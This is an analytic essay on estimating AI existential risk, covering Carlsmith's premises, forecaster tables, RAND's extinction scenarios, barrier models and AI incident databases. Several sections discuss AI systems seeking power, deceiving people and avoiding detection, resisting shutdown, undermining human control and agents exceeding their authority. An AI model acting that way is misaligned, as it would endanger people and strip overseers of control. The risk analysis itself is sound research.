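| 1. Affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters thought dangerous systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, but much less likely to do a trillion dollars of damage. These differences nearly cancel out, leaving the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 10.4% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith. They disagree much more about whether such a disaster would become an existential catastrophe, with the superforecasters' medians implying a 2% chance and Carlsmith's estimates 38%.

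Part of that gap is philosophical. Carlsmith points out that the sixth premise is largely a question of ethics, where skill at forecasting events is little help. But the fifth premise is about events, and the two sides' estimates of it differ by a factor of eight.

The next table multiplies out everyone's answers.

| Forecaster | Trillion-dollar disaster or worse | Chance of escalation | Existential catastrophe | Disaster that stops short |
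|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 46.8% | 93% | 43.5% | 3.2% |
| Eli Lifland | 39.5% | 76% | 30.0% | 9.5% |
| Ben Levinstein | 25.4% | 45% | 11.4% | 13.9% |
| Neel Nanda | 14.3% | 63% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 13.5% | 38% | 5.1% | 8.4% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 10.4% | 2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 8.8% | 40% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 5.2% | 10% | 0.5% | 4.7% |
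| Anonymous reviewer | 3.6% | 63% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 1.8% | 23% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| David Thorstad | 0.0045% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.0045% |

The reviewers disagree more about the early steps than about escalation, which is not true of Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Even without Thorstad, the reviewers' estimates of the trillion-dollar disaster differ by a factor of 26 and their escalation probabilities by a factor of nine. They disagreed about how soon anyone could build such systems (from 25% to 90% by 2070) and how hard alignment would be (from 15% to 80%). Thorstad put the alignment premise at 0.1% and wanted a better argument that capable systems would tend to seek power at all.

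Leaving Thorstad aside again, the reviewers' estimates of existential catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 100, but their estimates of a disaster that stops short of it differ by a factor of only about ten. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought an existential catastrophe more than 80 times as likely as Aschenbrenner did, yet he gave the lesser disaster a slightly lower probability. He expected trouble to be much more common than Aschenbrenner did, but hardly ever to stop at a trillion dollars in damage. Aschenbrenner thought people could probably correct misaligned systems, and that any they failed to correct might have values that were only subtly wrong, or even better than human values.

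Four of the nine reviewers rated the existential catastrophe as more likely than the disaster that stops short of it. Their answers are consistent, because anyone who puts the probability of escalation above 50% must rank the two that way. The model therefore doesn't imply that a survivable AI disaster is more likely than a takeover, as is commonly assumed. Which is more likely depends on the last two premises and on how many accidents, misuses and smaller losses one adds from outside the model.

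Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not move far towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such long-range questions.

### Does multiplying understate the risk?

Multiplying many probabilities below 100% tends to give a small number. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%. If people are reluctant to go above 80% or 90% for any single step, an author can lower the estimate by dividing the same story into more steps. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

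Correlated steps make the problem worse. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are hard to control. If they are, each of two failures has a 90% chance of happening, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. Each failure then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of both is 41%, not the 25% you get by multiplying 50% by 50%. This is because the first failure is strong evidence that the systems are hard to control, which raises the chance of the second to 82%. Carlsmith's method allows for this, since each probability is supposed to be estimated as if the earlier premises were true. But people find it hard to fully imagine a world where several unlikely things have already happened.

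The answers show signs of this effect. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median for all six premises together was 1%. This second discrepancy is weaker evidence because combining medians can mislead, as with the tournament's ratios. If the 1% is the better figure, a trillion-dollar disaster has about a 10% chance of escalating, and the gap with Carlsmith shrinks from a factor of 19 to four.

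Carlsmith raises the objection himself and replies that a model with few steps can have the opposite fault of hiding how many things must go wrong. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some outcomes do need many conditions. He checked his estimate by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. The shorter version also has no trillion-dollar step, so it can't be used to compare takeover with lesser disasters.

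Soares objects that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for humanity to lose power, whereas Soares would list what must go right for humanity to keep it. If survival needs several successes, multiplying their probabilities makes survival look unlikely. Carlsmith did restate his premises in positive terms, but as a series of separate ways things might turn out well, so the restatement doesn't answer the objection. The two framings should give the same probability, and when they don't, neither estimate deserves much confidence.

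A single chain also omits other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. Somebody might build such a system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that lacks one of his three properties might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Lifland's estimate rose from 30% to 35–40% when he included every kind of existential catastrophe AI might cause.

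*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how to add a second route:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

In this model, p₁ is the probability of transformative AI and p₂ the probability that it takes over. Doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, follows if the AI is badly aligned (p₃), or if it is well aligned but people can't correct it (p₄). Suppose p₁ and p₂ multiply to 20%, p₃ is 50% and p₄ is 30%. The probability of doom is then 10% from bad alignment alone and 13% from both routes together. The model leaves out disasters that people survive and recover from, so it can't be used to compare takeover with accidents. It also treats a takeover by an aligned AI that people can still correct as a good outcome, but definitions that require a loss of control wouldn't count this as a takeover.

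Some researchers map routes to takeover without multiplying factors together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces sudden and gradual loss of control as separate paths from hazard to harm, to find points where people could intervene. Sienicki and Sienicki reject a universal formula that multiplies factors such as capability and autonomy, because these factors matter differently on different routes. They give no probability of extinction. This avoids false precision but doesn't help a government judge whether takeover deserves more effort than, say, AI-assisted cyberattacks.

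When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also warns that his friends and colleagues are mostly people who worry about AI. The 8.4% is the difference between two products that depend on the same judgements, and taking the difference does not make it more reliable.

### Models with more than one level of harm

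Carlsmith's model has only one level of damage below permanent disempowerment. A fuller model would give the probability of every size of loss, as insurers do for hurricanes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the standard insurance version, in which a random number of events, N, each cause a random loss, Z:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

To use this method, someone must first specify how likely losses of each size are once an event occurs. The simplest choice is an exponential curve. If the average loss were $10 billion, the chance that an event cost more than $1 trillion would then be e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. A heavy-tailed curve makes large losses much more likely. If the probability fell tenfold with each tenfold increase in loss, a trillion-dollar event would be one hundredth as likely as a $10 billion event. A long record of small losses might fit either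 curve reasonably well, but the choice of curve would determine whether catastrophes matter to the risk estimate.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) presents a toy model in which losses stay at or near zero until some property of an AI system passes a critical value, beyond which they can be arbitrarily large. If AI risk works like this, even a long run of harmless years is weak evidence of safety. Carlsmith's warnings assume a pattern closer to failures that grow gradually. The toy model illustrates the possibility of a threshold but doesn't show that real AI systems have one.

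A severity scale can at least provide more thresholds. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines six levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, and gives dollar equivalents for them. Most of these work out to about $10 million a life, but the fourth level starts at $40 billion, or $1 million a life, and the top level at $400 trillion, or $800,000 a life. Carlsmith's trillion-dollar disaster would belong in the fourth level by cost. The paper provides the levels as categories for assessors to use and does not assign them probabilities.

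The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gives probabilities for five levels of harm, so it comes closest to a full distribution. However, "severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" loss begins at $100 billion, so a $50 billion disaster fits neither level. The researchers also concede that "authoritarian lock-in", which shares a level with one million deaths, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

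### What recent systems have changed

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that are easier to check, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Since then, more evidence has accumulated for some of these claims than for others.

The first two premises look more plausible than they did in 2021. AI has advanced faster than the tournament's forecasters expected. Carlsmith doubted the incentives mainly because specialised tools might do the work without any system that makes plans. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so there is a market for at least one of the properties he described.

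The evidence for the third and fourth premises is mixed. Ord found it partly reassuring that language models learn from so much writing about human values. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported that some systems had used their limited ability to undermine human control. It also judged the AI systems of mid-2025 too weak for a true loss of control, though systems have improved a great deal since. There are now real cases of agents exceeding their authority, but no misaligned system is known to have done damage anywhere near a trillion dollars.

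If the first two premises became certain and the other numbers stayed the same, Carlsmith's 2021 figures would give a 26% chance of the trillion-dollar disaster and a 9.9% chance of existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians would give 14.5% and 0.3%. Progress in AI would have raised both sides' estimates and widened the gap between them, because it doesn't bear directly on the fifth premise. To judge that premise, forecasters need an account of how damage from AI could spread and whether it could reach everyone.

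## Scenario studies: could an AI disaster reach everyone?

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the step from catastrophe to extinction. The researchers asked whether an AI system that tried to kill everyone could succeed, but not whether one would ever try.

### RAND's three scenarios

Michael Vermeer describes the project he proposed in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI system might use nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate.

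The RAND researchers didn't count the collapse of society as extinction, or even a disaster that killed nearly everyone. Vermeer points out that a disease killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The 2022 tournament counted any fall below 5,000 people as extinction, so some outcomes it counted as extinction would be survivable disasters by RAND's standard.

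The table combines Vermeer's account with passages from the study that The Sociable quotes in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Threat | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with every existing warhead | People are too numerous and too scattered |
| Engineered pandemic | The researchers could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive unless something sought them out |
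| Deliberate heating of the planet | Yes, in principle | Someone would have to hide a vast industrial effort |

The researchers say the last of these could refute their hypothesis, but that it is unclear what AI would contribute to it.

They also concluded that an AI system would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
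- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer considers extinction immensely hard to bring about but accepts that someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

He also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, meaning that somebody or something would have to be aiming at extinction. An AI system could acquire that aim without any human intending it, and the result would still be an AI accident in the broad sense. But RAND's finding rules out many other accidents as causes of extinction. A malfunction that caused a blackout, a market crash or even a nuclear war might kill millions, but nothing would then keep the disaster going until everyone was dead. If RAND is right, nearly all the extinction risk from these three threats comes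 from the few disasters driven by a determined and very capable actor.

The study is less conclusive about AI in general, because failing to find a route to extinction through nuclear weapons is little evidence about routes nobody examined. The researchers acknowledge that an actor could combine several methods, none of which would have to reach everyone by itself. They also warn that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could stay high even if enough people survived to rebuild.

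### Control before extinction

A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to inform public debate about such dangers, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that RAND got the order of events wrong. Conquerors usually kill only enough people to show that resistance is hopeless, and the rest submit. An AI system that gained control in this way would then be able to cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

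The reply's example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, to surrender. At the same rate, about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, a takeover of the whole world would kill about a million people. Measured by deaths, even a decisive takeover could therefore look like a moderate disaster, since it would only just reach the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe and would fall far short of the tournament's threshold of 800 million.

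The example also shows that people can reverse a loss of control, since Allied armies liberated the Netherlands by 1945. But those armies came from outside the country, and after a global takeover no outside force would be left to intervene. The reply suggests that people might not resist even at the start, because an AI system could manipulate what they read and believe, or hire them.

This is a good objection to RAND's framing of the question. The obstacles RAND identified mostly concern an attacker that has to act secretly and quickly, against people who would stop it if they understood what was happening. A system already in control would have much less need to hide. But the objection shows only that such a system could cause extinction, not that it would. Ord's suggestion that an AI might keep people alive because they interest it applies here too. So does RAND's point about maintenance,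 because a system that still depended on human engineers would have a strong reason not to kill them.

One commenter on the reply objected that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed. Another defended the reply, arguing that there would be "no hurry" because an AI system in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

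A simple calculation shows how much the lack of a deadline could matter. If an ordinary disaster leaves survivors with a 1% chance of dying out in the first year, and that chance halves every year as they recover, their total chance of dying out is about 2%. If an AI system instead stays in control and the chance remains at 1% a year, the total reaches 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries.

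The period a forecast covers then matters a great deal. If the takeover happened in 2090, only about 10% of the resulting extinctions would occur by 2100. So a forecaster could expect a takeover to end in extinction and still give a low probability of extinction this century.

However, the 1% annual figure may be misleading because it treats each year as a new, independent risk. If the system's goals were fixed, and there was a 20% chance that they required human extinction, waiting five centuries would not raise the chance above 20%. The long-run risk is as high as the calculation suggests only if the system's goals, or its need for people, keep changing.

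### Three barriers

In 2020, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, described a more general way to analyse the path to extinction. A disaster has to get past three layers of defence. Prevention stops it from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover if it does. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

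p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. RAND's study is about e, the last escalation probability.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify each risk by how it starts (its origin), how it grows (its scaling) and how it kills everyone (its endgame). The table gives three of their examples and adds the invented January blackout.

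| Disaster | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike that prevents farming | Natural | Global from the start | Ruins the habitat |
| Nuclear war after a false alarm | Accident | A few people trigger huge damage | Ruins the habitat |
| AI system that kills people to stop them interfering | Not foreseen by its makers | One technical advance has huge effects | Deliberately reaches everyone |
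| January blackout | Accident | Stays within one region | None |

A disaster can cause human extinction in only a few ways. To kill everyone directly, it must be everywhere that people could live, travel with them as a disease does, or be directed by an actor trying to reach them all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues dismiss the possibility that a disaster reaches everyone by chance as too unlikely. A disaster can also cause extinction indirectly, by ruining humanity's habitat or destroying some ability that humanity needs in the long run.

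They call the case with a deliberate actor "agency risk" and list machine intelligence among the possible actors. Such an actor might get past the last barrier more easily than an asteroid would, because it could anticipate people's plans for survival and respond to them, for example by finding out where the shelters are.

### The far tail and the separate mechanism

The main disagreement about the last step is whether an AI takeover is an extreme version of an ordinary disaster or a different kind of event.

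People who take the first view expect extinction to lie at the far tail of the same distribution as lesser disasters. Each further fraction of humanity is harder to kill than the last, because the remaining people are the most isolated, best prepared or most adaptable. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that it is unclear how plausible extinction is even from nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, although the lesser harm they could do fully justifies efforts to prevent them. If AI mainly makes those disasters more likely, it raises c and perhaps g but leaves e about as low as before.

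On the other view, a takeover is a separate mechanism because its cause survives the disaster. An AI system that has defeated every attempt to stop it still exists afterwards, with at least the abilities it used to win. Getting past the response barrier is therefore strong evidence that it can also get past the last barrier. A sceptic who takes a small g and a small e from the history of natural disasters and multiplies them would miss this connection.

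The two views can share one formula. Let q be the proportion of global AI catastrophes in which a system is still working against the survivors, a the chance of extinction in those cases, and b the chance of extinction in all the others. Then

e = q × a + (1 − q) × b

The table sets b at 0.1% and tries different values for the other two. All the numbers are invented.

| Proportion of catastrophes with a hostile system (q) | e if a is 5% | e if a is 50% |
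|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 25% |

The escalation probability in the bottom-right cell is about 170 times that in the top-left cell, though every row has the same chance of extinction from an ordinary disaster. Making b ten times smaller would hardly change the bottom row. Studies of how people survive eruptions and epidemics are evidence about b, so they can't resolve a disagreement with someone who thinks q and a are large.

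The formula also shows why the escalation probability depends on the smallest disaster a scale includes. Disasters with 50 casualties will mostly be malfunctions and crimes, so q is tiny and hardly any of them lead to extinction. Disasters that kill 800 million people are much harder to explain without something driving them, so q is probably higher. The tournament experts' 25% and Carlsmith's 38% are both escalation probabilities for severe disasters, so they don't apply to AI disasters in general.

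The views also favour different defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that halving any one of c, g or e halves the probability of extinction, but that a probability close to 100% may be very hard to halve. Someone who thinks that a hostile system would almost certainly kill any survivors should therefore concentrate on the first two barriers. If e is low, food stores and shelters may reduce it further.

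### What would count as evidence

Nobody can observe a takeover and then revise the estimate, but some earlier observations should shift opinion between the two views.

The far-tail view would gain support if harm from AI systems kept ending soon after people disconnected them, even as the systems became much more capable. It would also gain support if AI continued to depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. According to The Sociable, the RAND researchers argue that the infrastructure AI runs on today would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. A system that attacked while it still needed people to run that infrastructure would destroy itself, and the disaster, however terrible, would leave survivors.

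By contrast, evidence for a separate mechanism would include systems that kept operating after determined attempts to remove them, changed their methods in response to countermeasures, or ran factories and power stations with no staff. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a similar list of what AI would have to get much better at, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. It cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that current systems cannot cause a loss of control, but also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

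Those cases are a reason to raise q somewhat. They are much weaker evidence about a, because breaking into a computer network does not show whether an agent could find people in a remote valley.

### Three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki object to treating the last step as a single event. They distinguish three endpoints: extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. A catastrophe could lead to one or more of them.

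In a made-up example, a global AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of leading to extinction, a 5% chance of irreversible collapse, and a 30% chance of permanent disempowerment. Someone who counts only extinction would put the escalation probability at 1%, while someone who counts all three existential outcomes would put it between 30% and 36%, depending on how much the outcomes overlap. RAND's researchers and their critics may disagree less about what would happen than their conclusions suggest, because RAND counted only extinction, while the Observatory regards loss of control as the main existential threat.

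Sienicki and Sienicki write the total existential risk as the sum of two branches:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without a catastrophe)

Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints after a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The formula has no numbers because it is meant to keep the claims separate, not to be evidence for any of them. It follows from the definitions and can't show that a catastrophe would cause the outcome.

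The term on the right is easy to forget, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' barriers don't cover it, since they start with a catastrophe and end with extinction. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and one in five catastrophes becomes existential, which contributes 1% to the total. If there is also a 2% chance that people lose power permanently without any catastrophe, the total is 3%, and two thirds of it comes from futures in which a scale based on deaths would show no disaster.

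### Harms that add up

Some researchers doubt that an existential catastrophe must happen in a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the "decisive" risk of a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

Her main example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, and criminals use AI to break into household devices. Governments watch everyone, nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs are gone, and rival blocs have split the world economy. None of this is an existential catastrophe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful citizens riot, damaged governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

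The same cyberattack on a healthier world might have caused only a few terrible weeks. On this account, the probability of escalation depends on the state of the world as much as on the disaster, and years of lesser harm can raise it before anything dramatic happens. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a related point about catastrophes that come close together, using the deadliest accident in aviation history as an example. A terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted flights to an airport, which became so congested that it had to stop keeping taxiing planes separate from those taking off, and two planes collided on the runway.

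If Kasirzadeh is right, sorting incidents by severity could hide the danger. Each harm might fall below the threshold for a catastrophe, so an official who looked at them one at a time would find nothing existential. Work on fraud, surveillance or job losses would also reduce existential risk, so the usual choice between "present harms" and "existential risk" would be partly false. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, similarly describes AI in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" of incremental harms that weaken institutions.

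Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global.

Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a poor reason to expect it to be permanent. In the barrier model, it raises g, but it is less clear that it raises e. Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere, and most recovered within a few years. Connections also let undamaged places help damaged ones. Her scenario ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse possible, but it doesn't explain what would stop the survivors of 2040 from rebuilding by 2140.

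Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She argues that acknowledging the complexity would help people design better monitoring, and she proposes computer simulations to refine the hypothesis. She accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. But until someone can say which harms accumulate and where the critical threshold lies, it is hard to distinguish a society nearing collapse from one that is coping with many problems. One useful sign of approaching collapse would be if societies took longer to recover from each successive shock.

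Unlike her scenario, gradual disempowerment could happen without a collapse. Companies, governments and individuals could hand over one decision after another to AI, each time for sensible reasons, until people could no longer take them back. The economy might grow throughout. One researcher behind *Gradual Disempowerment* writes in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that humanity could be disempowered and go extinct either quickly, through a rogue AI system, or by this slower route. He thinks such an outcome could be more likely than not.

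Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter test, under which delegation, even on a huge scale, isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep a realistic way to change the arrangement. They separate how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that people will lose it for good. A country that lets AI systems run its hospitals and courts might have little day-to-day influence over them but still be able to vote to replace them. The worrying change would be losing that ability, which might cause no deaths or financial losses for years.

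### Recovery after collapse

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call whether a global collapse would be permanent "an open and important question". A civilisation that never recovered might die out in a later disaster that a more advanced society could have prevented. If collapse is likely to be permanent, disasters well short of extinction account for much of the existential risk, and there is a strong case for spending more on resilience. If people nearly always recover, the risk comes mainly from the few disasters that can kill everyone or keep survivors from rebuilding.

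Civilisation arose independently several times, which gives some hope that survivors of a disaster could rebuild it. But the recorded collapses were regional, and other societies survived to trade with the people who remained or to pass on what they had lost. Survivors of a global collapse might have no such neighbours. They would have books and tools that the first city-builders lacked, but perhaps also a damaged climate.

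Sienicki and Sienicki warn against confusing a long collapse with an irreversible one. A society that takes 500 years to recover has still recovered, despite enormous suffering. It would need only enough capacity for a viable future, not today's institutions or technology. Showing that a collapse is permanent requires evidence that something would keep preventing recovery, not just a high death toll.

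Where people live would affect their chances of surviving a global catastrophe. *No Place to Hide?* reviews which places would best withstand seven kinds, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and large cyberattacks. No place is resilient to all seven. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, but it would still need to trade and cooperate with other countries. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems help, although some conflict with one another.

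Researchers disagree about how much purpose-built shelters would add. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite an argument that they would make little difference, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some protection. But they suggest that permanently staffed underground refuges might help against both pandemics and deliberate actors. A refuge from an AI system that was looking for survivors would have to be secret as well as remote, which rules out islands that do well in a pandemic, since their locations are known.

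If people gradually lost power to AI systems, food stores and shelters would do little to help them regain authority. Their recovery would depend on whether they could still run essential services without those systems. In the hypothetical January blackout, the engineers could restart the grid because they still knew how it worked. If the company had relied on the AI system for 30 years and had no such engineers left, switching it off could have been more dangerous than leaving it in charge.

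## Records of AI incidents

Nobody has seen an AI takeover, but smaller harms from AI are in the news every day. Cars have crashed while driving themselves, police have arrested the wrong people because of faulty face recognition, and fraudsters have cloned the voices of their victims' relatives. Several organisations keep lists of such incidents, and these lists are the best evidence for the view that smaller harms are more probable and more pressing than takeover. AI will almost certainly cause more of these harms next year, whatever one thinks about the goals of future machines.

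That argument is very hard to dispute for harms of the sizes already on the lists, but it is less clear what the lists show about larger harms.

### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which ones describe a distinct incident. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its entries from this database and adds severity ratings. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that uses language models to sort news stories and also counts "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

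| Record | Entries | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents | Spring 2026 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 incidents | Second half of 2026 |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Spring 2026 |
| OECD monitor | About 19,565 incidents and hazards | December 2026 |

The spring figures come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The later ones come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* and the OECD's site. By mid-November, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's home page was number 1828, though entry numbers can be slightly higher than the total count of incidents.

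The OECD's total is so much larger partly because its software can enter one event several times. If two articles about the same event appear more than four days apart, the software may treat them as separate incidents. It also picks up general articles about a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's records for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three cases remained.

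The MIT AI Risk Initiative classes about half of the tracker's incidents as intentional, so the total is roughly twice the number of AI accidents, in the sense of unintended harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker as of June 10, 2026. The largest category was malicious actors, with 567 incidents, followed by failures and limitations of AI systems, with 314. Most incidents in the malicious category are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to unreliable or incapable systems fell.

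### Severity ratings

Most recorded incidents do little measurable harm. In the June data, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents scored 1 for direct financial harm, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Only ten scored 5. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96% of incidents in a case study of self-driving vehicles were rated negligible or minor.

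One of the deadliest entries concerns the Boeing 737 MAX. An automated flight-control system repeatedly pushed down the noses of two of these aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The tracker gives this entry a 4 for physical harm. The system followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so many people wouldn't call it AI. The database includes automated systems of every kind, and it would record far fewer mass deaths under a narrower definition.

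Suicides are more typical of the recent serious cases. The people who died, often teenagers, had confided in chatbots for months, and their families have sued the companies. One of the larger frauds is an alleged romance scam in Taiwan. Prosecutors say a group used voice-changing software to take at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model produces the ratings. The model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then rates each of ten types of harm from that list alone, because commentary in news reports had led it to misclassify some incidents. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm, so the ratings cannot be used to compare the severity of a data breach with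 that of a plane crash.

Humans also disagree about severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts each made 100 severity ratings across ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least that closely, but 0.31 is weak agreement, and ten incidents is a very small sample.

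An error of one level can be large because each level can cover a wide range of harm. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which drew on Mylius's scale, "substantial" financial loss runs from $1 million to $100 million and "severe" loss from $100 million to $10 billion. "Severe" physical harm runs from about 100 casualties to a million deaths. If the tracker uses similar bands, the 737 MAX crashes would get the same rating as a disaster 2,000 times as deadly.

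The ten incidents at the top level for financial harm are also puzzling, because that level begins at $100 billion in the Delphi study. It would be hard to name ten AI incidents that each cost even $10 billion, so either the tracker's threshold is lower or the model rated some incidents too highly.

Even with perfect ratings, the ranking of harms would depend on how an analyst summarised the ratings. Giudici and colleagues used two kinds of index. One rises as more incidents receive high ratings, and for direct harm it puts malicious content first and environmental damage last. The other measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five levels, and it swaps those two positions. Environmental damage comes first on this index because almost every incident has the same rating for it, "negligible". An older page of the tracker mentions only one incident with a higher rating for direct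 environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues suggest the second index could help identify harms that need attention, but they warn that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity.

### Missing incidents and missing denominators

An incident reaches a public database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, records the incident and tells somebody, and the database then picks up and accepts the report. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the losses compound from stage to stage. If half the cases got through each of six stages, only one in 64 would reach the database.

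The databases are most likely to include dramatic events with an identifiable English-speaking victim, while a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a poor country has almost no chance of being included. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) also finds that harms which build up over time seldom appear. Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating damage would begin with such harms, so the databases would give poor warning of it.

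Press coverage also skews which kinds of failures get recorded. According to *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), 29 of the 72 reliability failures recorded up to October 2021 involved deaths or injuries. That 40% share is very likely higher than the share among all AI failures, because journalists are more likely to write about failures that hurt someone.

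Reports of AI incidents are rising quickly. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reports that they grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. But the increase could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists are more interested in it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases. Public attention to AI increases reporting, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as their number has grown.

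To separate these explanations, researchers need to know the exposure, meaning how often people use the systems in situations where harm could occur. Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure for American users who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm by combining OpenAI's figures on its own users with surveys and web traffic data.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
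| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
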